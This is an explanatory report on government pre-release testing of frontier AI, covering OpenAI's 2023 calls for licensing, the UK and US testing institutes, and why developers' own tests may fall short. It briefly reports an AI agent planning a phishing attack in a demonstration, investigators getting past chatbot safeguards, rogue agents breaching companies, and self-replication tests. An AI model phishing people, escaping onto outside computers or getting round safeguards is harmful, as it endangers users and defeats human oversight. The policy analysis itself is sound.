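# Government safety evaluation of frontier AI before release, and what OpenAI's 2023 call for regulation implied

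## What is being asked of the labs

Since 2023 governments have asked the companies that build the most capable AI models (the labs) to let government testers examine new models before release. The request comes when a company has finished a model and set a launch date. A government body asks for access to the model for some weeks before the launch, so that its staff can find out whether it would help someone break into an electricity grid or make a nerve agent. By then the company has run its own tests, and its employees may have worked with the model for months, which the field calls internal deployment. The questions are whether the company should agree and whether the law should give it a choice. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, which would have left companies no choice. As of December 2026, American labs still submit their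 models voluntarily.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The frontier moves, and their predecessors of two years ago no longer qualify, so any rule about frontier models needs a threshold of capability, computing power or company revenue above which it applies. The British government's AI Safety Institute could not test every release, so it chose models by estimated risk, which it judged from the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

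A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would cause severe harm. For the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, the institute worked on a small example with METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do on their own. They gave an agent one instruction, to steal the login details of a university student who had volunteered to be the target. The agent planned a phishing attack, researched the student accurately and drafted the email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. The institute presented this as a demonstration for policymakers and did not claim it was rigorous, but a real evaluation follows the same steps, in which testers set a harmful task and record how far the model gets. In a pre-release evaluation, testers do this, and also probe the model's protections, before people outside the developer can use it.

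Safeguards are measures that stop a deployed model from using or sharing a dangerous capability. Examples include a chatbot refusing to explain how to build a bomb and a company suspending the account of a user who keeps asking. A model can have both a dangerous capability and good safeguards, but someone may find a way round the safeguards. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to do this in covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, they got past the safeguards on each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, so the results cannot be used to rank the four products.

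An audit is an outside check on whether a developer follows stated rules or its own safety policy. If a company has publicly promised to run a biological-weapons test before every launch, an evaluator runs the test, while an auditor asks for the records of it and may never use the model. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*, a post for the law firm Baker McKenzie.

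Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission to develop or release a model, and the government can withdraw that permission. Nuclear operators, for example, need a licence before they start a reactor and can lose it later.

### Five arrangements

Governments can combine these parts into regimes that vary widely in strictness. Most proposals fit one of five arrangements, listed here from loosest to strictest.

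1. The developer tests alone. It chooses the tests, reads the results and releases the model when it sees fit. This was the normal state of affairs until late 2023, and in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) ministers complained that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify what the companies found.
2. The developer gives a government voluntary access. Officials test the model and tell the developer what they found. The developer decides what to do about it, and can decline to take part next time.
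3. A test is compulsory but advisory. The developer must hand over the model and let the testers finish, and may then release it whatever they report.
4. A test is compulsory and a bad result can stop release.
5. The developer needs a licence to develop or release the model at all.

Voluntary access lets government officials learn of dangers that private testing would reveal only to the developer. Compulsory testing, even if it is only advisory, also covers the companies that would have refused, which may well be the ones with the most to hide. An advisory test gives officials no power over the release, but a developer that released a model against a written warning would have a hard time justifying that decision after an accident.

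If the government has the power to block a release, it makes the final decision instead of the company. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft of this kind in September, and a House bill of 10 November would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that, under the House bill, release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the government failed to complete its review in time. That exception helps to distinguish a blocking power from a licence, under which a company cannot release a model until it receives permission. A government may also require a licence before training begins, when there is no finished model to test.

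A legislature can add audits to any of the five arrangements, including the one in which the developer does all the testing itself, so audits are not a step on this scale.

### Volunteering and supporting a law

Whether a lab should submit its models voluntarily today is a separate question from whether it should support a law that binds it and its rivals, though public argument often confuses the two. A lab can refuse to volunteer and still support the law without contradicting itself.

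Suppose n labs would each gain b if all of them put their models through a government test, because an accident at one lab brings lawsuits and public anger down on the rest. Each lab's testing contributes an equal part of that gain, b/n. Testing costs a lab c in staff time and delay. If its rivals launch untested models in the meantime, it also loses customers worth s. A lab that volunteers alone ends up with b/n − c − s, while a lab under a law that binds everyone ends up with b − c. With five labs and the invented values b = 10, c = 4 and s = 3, a lab loses 5 by volunteering alone and gains 6 under the law.

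If every lab volunteered, each would still get 6, but the arrangement would not be stable. A lab that stayed out while the other four submitted their models would get 8 from their efforts and bear none of the burden. This is the usual argument for requiring labs to submit their models by law, and a lab that makes it is not hypocritical merely because it waits for the law before submitting its own.

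The model does not fit events since 2024 very well, because several labs did volunteer for testing. It leaves out goodwill and what a lab gains from the testers, who may know classified facts about weapons that no company knows. It also assumes that each test benefits every lab equally, though the lab whose AI causes a disaster would presumably suffer most. A lab that takes the danger seriously should place a high value on testing its own AI, whatever its rivals do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Anyone who believes a figure like that has a strong reason to volunteer at once.

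Conversely, a company can consistently favor voluntary access and oppose a law, because voluntary access lets it negotiate the terms and leave. A company also gives up little by supporting a law while it has no prospect of passing. A lab's position on voluntary access is therefore poor evidence of its position on a law, and vice versa.

### The two government testers

Britain moved first when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of the Bletchley Park summit. The institute made permanent the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had existed for about four months, and was to test new frontier models before and after release. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes messages of support from Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On the same day, governments and companies agreed that both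 had a role in testing the next generation of models. Sunak's reason, given in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, was that only the developers had tested their models until then, and the public should not rely on them to "mark their own homework". The agreement had no legal force. Bracknell News reported that Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be necessary, but wanted to move quickly without laws.

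UK ministers limited the AI Safety Institute's powers. In its founding paper, the government stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. By February 2024 the institute had two dozen researchers, and it called its work a "supplementary layer of oversight".

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI below). In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute now sits in the Cabinet Office. UK AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and pre-deployment access to leading models.

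The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after public release, and it planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

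Under President Trump, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick announced the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The department also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which makes it in part an advocate for the companies whose models it tests.

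On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the model itself could do. The agreements now also allowed work in classified settings, and CAISI had renegotiated the earlier ones to match the new administration's directives. With five large developers signed up, an American lab now has only a weak argument that volunteering would put it at a disadvantage to its main domestic rivals. There are still gaps, since neither of NIST's two announcements names Meta or any Chinese developer.

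### Where things stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to show a frontier model to the government before release. A June executive order invites labs to give the government access for up to 30 days and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had completed a framework for such tests, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. The White House had still not published the framework more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not judge what the labs had agreed to.

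In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors. Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The wording doesn't specify whether the auditor each company hires will test models or check paperwork.

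Some states have gone further than the federal government, though they have not moved towards government testing. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Tam describes the state duties as disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and, in Illinois, audits.

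Congress may change this. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their margins at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Ted Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, hopes to pass a bill on emergency shutdown powers before the old Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Proposals for compulsory evaluation, incident reporting and federal safety standards are also circulating, some with Republican sponsors. But on 4 December AP found no clear consensus about which of them could become law, and lawmakers had not settled whether a federal statute should override existing state rules.

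## What OpenAI proposed in 2023

Between May and July 2023, a few months after releasing GPT-4, then its most advanced model, OpenAI set out what it wanted from governments in prepared statements and in Altman's on-the-spot answers to senators. Its requests varied. Altman made the strictest demands in his spoken answers, and OpenAI's written submissions the following month were milder.

### The hearing of 16 May

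Altman testified under oath before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Several senators thought Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and did not want to repeat the mistake. According to the committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

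In the prepared text of *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called it vital that companies working on the most powerful models meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release and publication of the results. To that end, he said the government "should consider" combining licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" with incentives to comply, though he gave no example of an incentive. He also wanted a wide range of experts and organisations to write the standards and keep them up to date, and governments to work out how to apply licensing globally.

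The proposal left open whether companies would have to register their models or get a licence for them, and the difference matters a good deal. A company that registers a model can carry on once it has told the government that the model exists, whereas a company that needs a licence has to wait for the government's decision. The duties to test and publish are also fairly light, because a developer can meet both even if its model does badly, as long as it publishes the result.

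Altman went further when senators on the Judiciary Committee questioned him. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power and asked whether OpenAI's tools should need a licence too. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham then asked whether an agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking its licence away. "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do," Altman replied. Graham's questions were leading, and Altman risked little by agreeing with a powerful senator.

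His answer to John Kennedy is better evidence, because Kennedy left the content to him. Kennedy asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman gave the Senate Judiciary Committee three:

1. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". It could withdraw the licence and would ensure that developers met safety standards.
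2. Those standards would centre on dangerous-capability evaluations, and a developer could not release a model until it had passed particular tests. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
3. Independent experts would audit the model, in addition to the company and the agency, and say whether it met the stated safety thresholds.

In the prepared testimony, Altman had asked for testing. Here he asked for tests that a model must pass, so a developer could not meet its duty by publishing a failing score. His third item also goes beyond a usual audit, which checks a company against its own rules. He wanted the experts to look at how the model itself performed on particular questions, which amounts to a second evaluation.

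Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary subcommittee, asked about an open letter that had called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman thought a pause of fixed length was the wrong way to frame the issue. He said the important things were audits, red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and safety standards that a model must pass "before training". Applying standards before training would put the check earlier than his answer to Kennedy did, at a point when there is no model yet to examine. Altman added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months.

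### What Marcus and Montgomery wanted

Marcus also wanted a new agency, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. He asked the Senate Judiciary Committee for a safety review before widespread deployment, a monitoring body that could recall products after release, and public funding for research on making AI trustworthy. To get a licence, a developer would have to make a safety case, an argument that the benefits of its product outweigh the harms. Qualified outside reviewers would judge whether the developer had addressed enough of the dangers.

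Marcus and Altman agreed on much, but Marcus wanted review to depend on how many people a product reached, while Altman wanted it to depend on what a model could do. Marcus worried about companies putting systems in front of 100 million people without any outside review. He was content to let smaller releases go ahead, since problems might come to light while they were still containable. A rule based on reach would very probably have covered ChatGPT in 2023. Altman did not think the models of the time were capable enough to need the rule he proposed.

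Montgomery disagreed with them both. IBM favoured "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for those that pose the greatest risk to people. Companies would disclose what data they had trained a system on and how it performed, and would carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses. When Graham asked her whether the country needed an agency for AI, she told the Senate Judiciary Committee, "I don't think so", and on licences she said only "some of them, potentially, yes". Cory Booker later got her to agree that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. But in a subsequent opinion piece for The Hill, Montgomery (2023) urged Congress to make better use of existing agencies and "not create something new from scratch".

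IBM's plan would place the duties largely on whoever deploys a system, such as a bank that uses it to score loan applicants, while OpenAI's would place them on the company that builds the model. Mazie Hirono's observation that the same tool can write a joke or an election fraud favours OpenAI's approach, because a regulator who looks only at uses will struggle to tell the two apart in advance. On the other side, Montgomery reasonably warned that companies were already causing harm, for example through election misinformation, and that Congress should hold them to account with or without an agency. A licence for future models would not address those existing harms.

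Altman and one of the industry's sharper critics both supported creating an agency. OpenAI's position was distinctive because the head of a leading developer wanted pass-or-fail tests for his own kind of product, starting with models that did not exist yet.

### The texts that followed

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two of his OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The post discusses AI dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence, the field's name for a system that can match people across most kinds of work. The three thought that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites, for such systems.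 The new authority could inspect any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a system.

This is the clearest statement in any of the 2023 texts that a public body would do the testing itself. It is also the proposal furthest in the future, since the three men wrote that such an authority would "eventually" be needed. They proposed that companies first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily and that individual countries then write it into law. They also suggested an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year, which Altman had not raised with the senators.

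In the post, OpenAI said companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, which it called burdensome. It said the risks of existing systems seemed "commensurate with other Internet technologies". Altman had sounded more worried the week before, when he told senators that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong", though he may have had later systems in mind on both occasions.

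In June OpenAI replied to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's telecoms agency, which had asked how the government should hold AI developers to account. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supports registration and licensing for "future generations" of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer could need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than "models previously shown to be safe". OpenAI also suggested licensing the companies that supply computing power, which would give the government a way to enforce the rule because training a frontier model requires a great many chips.

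The comment is weaker than the spoken proposal in one important respect, because it has the developer carry out the assessment. OpenAI wrote that licensees "could be required to perform pre-deployment risk assessments" and adopt up-to-date safeguards. It did not name a licensing body or mention government testing. It wrote that the work of outside assessors "may be increasingly valuable", but that it was unclear how to choose them, what incentives they should have and what standard they should apply. OpenAI said that it chose its own outside testers at the time, mostly academics and industry professionals.

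Kennedy had also asked Altman to send him the details of the tests, and Altman had agreed. Kennedy's written question asked for a specific list of tests that a model has to pass before release. In his reply of 22 June, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) described how OpenAI made its own decisions. A safety board reviewed only models likely to be significantly more capable than earlier ones. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of requests in a risky category. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a stable point that it considered safe enough. For the dangerous-capability evaluations, Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, which reported OpenAI's tests of that model.

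OpenAI gave Kennedy a description of a process but no list of pass marks. Five weeks after calling for specific tests, it had not suggested any, though it was the company best placed to do so. Nobody else had a list of pass marks either, and Altman wrote that several labs were still researching standardised evaluations. But a licensing agency cannot fail a model because its developer's understanding has not converged.

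On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, and to report publicly on capabilities and limitations. OpenAI had told the NTIA in June that it saw a role for such commitments even before new laws took effect. The companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments and gave no public body a right to examine a model. Commitments that concerned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, and the text named GPT-4 as an example of a model they did not cover.

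The other document was a research paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and more than twenty colleagues. At least three of them, Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI. The superintelligence post thanks Leung and Brundage by name for their help. Anderljung and his colleagues argued that self-regulation was a useful first step but that governments would have to do more. They called for processes to set safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways to enforce the standards. The enforcement options they considered included licences and supervisory authorities with enforcement powers. Their initial standards included risk assessment before deployment, outside scrutiny of the model, and monitoring after release. The paper was written by people from several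 companies and universities and does not bind their employers, but it is hard to argue that Altman was improvising when he spoke of licences, because people on his staff were working on the same scheme in detail.

### One model under the 2023 proposal

Suppose OpenAI plans a new model, M, which it expects to be much more capable than GPT-4. The steps below show what OpenAI was asking for in such a case. They take Altman's answers to the senators literally and use the post and the NTIA comment to fill the gaps.

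1. Before training, OpenAI applies for a licence to create M and tells the agency about the planned training run. Without the licence it cannot start, and a licensed computing provider would refuse to rent it the chips.
2. When training ends, OpenAI runs its own tests. It checks whether M can help design a new pathogen and whether M can copy itself onto an outside server.
3. The agency makes its own assessment against the published standards. Altman did not spell this step out for Kennedy, but he wanted audits "not just from the company or the agency", which assumes that the agency assesses the model too.
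4. Outside experts check M against the same thresholds.
5. Say that M passes the pathogen test but copies itself to the outside server in 3 attempts out of 20, and the standard allows none. (The numbers are invented.) OpenAI may not release M, even if a rival is launching that week. It can retrain the model or change its safeguards, and submit it again.
6. If M passes and goes on sale, the agency can still withdraw the licence, for instance because OpenAI concealed a result. OpenAI then loses the right to work on models of this class.

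At step 5, OpenAI gives up the final decision on its own product. As of December 2026, federal law has not required any American lab to do that, since officials who test a model can only advise. A company that meant what Altman said would also have to accept that any test strict enough to catch a dangerous model will sometimes stop a harmless one, and that the developer would then lose months of sales.

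The NTIA comment supports a much gentler version. OpenAI would get its licence, carry out step 2 and file a risk assessment, and the government might only have to confirm that the assessment exists. Steps 3 and 4 would be optional, and step 5 would depend on how OpenAI interpreted its own results. Both versions are called licensing. The stricter version is based on the chief executive's sworn testimony, and the gentler one on a submission that the company had time to draft. OpenAI did not say which should prevail where they differ.

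### What OpenAI left open

The most important gap in the proposal was the threshold for which models it would cover. Jon Ossoff told Altman that any law would have to define its scope, and asked him to try. Altman offered the Senate Judiciary Committee two methods. The easier was to set an amount of computing power, which the government would have to revise as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought harder to write but more accurate. He did not suggest a figure for computing power. He wanted to follow up later on the capabilities, but when Ossoff pressed him he named the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

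A capability threshold works poorly for a licence that a developer needs before training, because nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. Regulators would have to rely on the developer's forecast. That is presumably why OpenAI wrote of models "likely to prove" more capable and described their need for computing power as a promising basis for extra duties. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins.

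Nobody at the hearing settled who would pay for the agency. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that an agency without enough money and scientific expertise would fail, and told the witnesses that "you guys will run circles around them". On staffing, Altman offered only to recommend qualified people. Charging the labs fees would make the agency depend on the companies it judged, while a taxpayer-funded agency would have to compete with those companies for the same few specialists.

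OpenAI did not suggest how long a test could take either. The only guide was its own experience with GPT-4, which, Altman wrote, it had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving before release. An agency that started only when the company had finished could add months to that. A statute needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the agency misses it, as in the House bill of November 2026. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked agency will let models through without finishing its tests, but if it counts as refusal, the agency can block models without giving a reason.

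The gap that bore most directly on safety was the lack of required testing before internal deployment. The licence would have covered a model's development, but Altman attached the tests to the moment when a company deploys it "into the world". OpenAI's staff could have used M for months between the end of training and that moment. A model that can copy itself and escape, which was Altman's own example, can do so from inside the company, so a test just before public release may come too late. Altman told Hawley that OpenAI might one day find a reason to stop training a model for fear of what it would create in the process, but he did not turn that concern into a rule.

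### On which side of the line GPT-4 fell

Altman never gave the threshold a value, but he made it fairly clear that OpenAI's products at the time were below it. When Hirono told him she could not picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI, he answered that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" and that he had in mind the approach to artificial general intelligence, which might take a long time. The post, the NTIA comment and the White House commitments also indicate that the products were below the threshold, and the commitments mention them by name.

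One of Altman's answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee does not fit with the others. When Hawley asked about language models and elections, Altman said the models' general ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his "areas of greatest concern", with an election due the following year. Marcus cited a study, not yet peer-reviewed, which found that interacting with opinionated language models changed users' views. Ossoff later asked for a licensing threshold, and Altman proposed the ability to influence beliefs. Read literally, that threshold covers GPT-4 and perhaps some weaker models. Altman was thinking aloud, at Ossoff's invitation, and probably meant much stronger persuasion. But a legislator who took him at his word would have drafted a law requiring OpenAI to get a license for its main product.

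The vagueness was useful to OpenAI. It could ask for an agency with the power to close companies while GPT-4 stayed on sale with no licence, compulsory test or outside auditor. If Altman had proposed a numerical threshold, senators could have asked why it was just above GPT-4, or what would happen to GPT-4 if it was below. Without one, each listener could imagine a different threshold, and a senator worried about chatbots in the next election could believe that the licence would deal with them. OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence of whether it intended this.

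There is a respectable case for exempting GPT-4 from licensing. Licences are expensive, and Altman wanted them for models that could escape control or help to make a new pathogen, which he did not think existing models could do. He also argued that a low threshold would hurt start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. (Critics replied that licences protect the largest companies wherever the threshold is set.) On this view, the advice to start building the agency in 2023 was sound even if it had nothing to license at first, because an agency takes years to staff and should be ready when dangerous models arrive.

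The formula in the NTIA comment has its own problem, because what has been "previously shown to be safe" changes over time. OpenAI did not say who had to show it or to whom. If a developer's own report is enough, GPT-4 became part of the baseline as soon as OpenAI published its System Card. The formula also compares only capabilities, although the safety of GPT-4 depended in part on how OpenAI sold it. Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI offered its most capable models through its own services and an interface for outside developers, which let it watch for misuse and act on it. Under the formula, a rival could publish the parameters of an equally capable model without a licence, and nobody could then monitor or withdraw that model.

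Later flagships, however, are not exempt under either reading. If the baseline stays at GPT-4, every model that clearly surpasses GPT-4 is above it. If the baseline rises with each model shown to be safe, a new flagship still starts above it, because developers intend each flagship to outperform all earlier models. The exemption OpenAI wrote for itself in 2023 covered its existing products but not substantially better models.

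## Why a company's own safety tests may not be enough

When Altman asked the Senate for outside auditors and tests that a model must pass, he assumed that a developer's own testing should not settle whether its model goes on sale. This assumption needs a defence, because the developer knows the model better than anyone else and will take much of the blame if something goes wrong. Four arguments support it: the developer bears only part of the harm, it judges its own product, it falls behind rivals while it delays release, and it lacks the classified knowledge of weapons and attacks that governments have. Each argument can be accepted without the others, and they do not all lead to the same remedy.

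### The developer bears only part of the harm

Suppose a firm must decide whether to release a finished model. All the figures here are invented. The release is worth $3 billion to society, of which $2 billion goes to the firm. There is a 2 per cent chance that the model causes a disaster costing $200 billion. The firm would have to pay a tenth of that, and other people would bear the rest.

| | The firm | Society, including the firm |
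|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $2bn | $3bn |
| Cost if the disaster happens | $20bn | $200bn |
| Expected cost at a 2% risk | $0.4bn | $4bn |
| Expected result of releasing | gain of $1.6bn | loss of $1bn |
| Risk above which release no longer pays | 10% | 1.5% |

The firm releases the model because its expected cost is $0.4 billion and its gain is $2 billion. For society, the expected cost is $4 billion and the gain is $3 billion, so waiting would be better. This can happen even if no one at the firm is reckless or misjudges the risk.

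The firm would decide against release if it had to pay for more than half of the harm, because half of the expected $4 billion equals its whole gain. The release would be worthwhile for society if the risk fell below 1.5 per cent, which better safeguards could achieve. Cutting the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would save society $2 billion in expected harm. But it would save the firm only $0.2 billion, so a firm that considered only its own finances would refuse to spend more than that on safeguards.

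The same argument predicts that labs will test their models, but for too short a time. Suppose that 2 in every 100 models of this kind are certain to cause the disaster, that the other 98 are harmless, and that a perfect test can tell them apart. With the test, the firm earns $2 billion in 98 cases out of 100, an average of $1.96 billion. Without it, the firm averages $1.6 billion, so the test is worth $0.36 billion to the firm. Society would be better off not releasing the model untested, and with the test it gains $3 billion in 98 cases out of 100, so the test is worth $2.94 billion to society. If each week of delay costs the firm $0.1 billion and society $0.15 billion, the firm will test for at most 3.6 weeks, while testing would benefit society even if it took up to 19.6 weeks.

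The conclusion depends heavily on the size of the risk, which nobody can measure. If the true chance of disaster is one in a thousand, the expected harm is $0.2 billion, and a regulator who blocked the release would cost society almost $3 billion. A critic of government testing can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion by estimating the risk at below 1.5 per cent.

### The developer judges its own product

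In practice, unlike in the example, someone has to estimate the risk, and in the leading labs the people with the final say also run the business. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of internal safety leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy.

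This matters more because the tests often do not give clear answers, as Anthropic (2026) admitted in February 2026. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Also in February, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but Anthropic (2026) conceded that such judgements were "more subjective than we would like". When evidence is this unclear, a person who hopes to launch a model next week can interpret it too favourably without being dishonest.

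Anthropic says it took the cautious view in unclear cases and added safeguards. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company's earlier policy gave it an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that finding would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

The developer also chooses what to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, and it didn't need any outsider's agreement to do so. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Two years earlier Altman had suggested to senators that a model's ability to influence people's beliefs could be a threshold for requiring a licence. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion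 through usage rules and investigations of misuse, which may be the better method for a harm that builds up slowly.

An outside tester may still depend on the lab it evaluates. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues for independent testing but acknowledges that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them. Even METR, the non-profit that worked with the British institute in 2023, receives computing credits from labs whose models it tests. A tester that needs a lab's goodwill to see its next model has some reason to test the current one less rigorously. This is a reason to prefer testers with their own funding and a right of access that labs cannot withdraw.

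### Rivals gain when one company waits

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months to test GPT-4 but only days to test o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. One of them said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

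Other complaints concerned how OpenAI tested its models. Testers can retrain a model on specialist data, for example in virology, to find out what a determined criminal could get from it. This is slow and expensive, and according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. Some tests also used intermediate versions of a model rather than the one released to the public. The sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

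OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the intermediate versions were almost identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Financial Times's sources were anonymous, and a short test with good tools may well find more than a long one without them. OpenAI also reported that its internal safety group had judged o3 below the company's High threshold for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. That is only mildly reassuring, because the group relied on OpenAI's own evaluations, whose quality was in question. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, testers of GPT-4 had found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. OpenAI would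 have to show that its automated tests could now find such capabilities within a week.

Four days after the story appeared, OpenAI published the new version of its framework, which said the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but the company would make these judgements itself.

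Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge, in place since 2023, to pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It blamed a "collective action problem", arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and it needs time to match them. Neither condition covers the most likely case, a close race against at least one careless competitor.

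The reasoning is sound for a single company, as a change to the invented example shows. Suppose a rival will release a similar model anyway, which creates the 2 per cent risk, and the firm's own release would raise it to 2.5 per cent. The firm's release then adds $1 billion of expected harm. Even if the firm had to pay for all of that added harm, it would go ahead, because it would gain $2 billion. The rival can make the same calculation, and each firm can truthfully say that its own release made little difference to the risk. Together, though, the two releases cause $5 billion of expected harm. If the two models together are worth $4 billion to society, it would be better off with neither.

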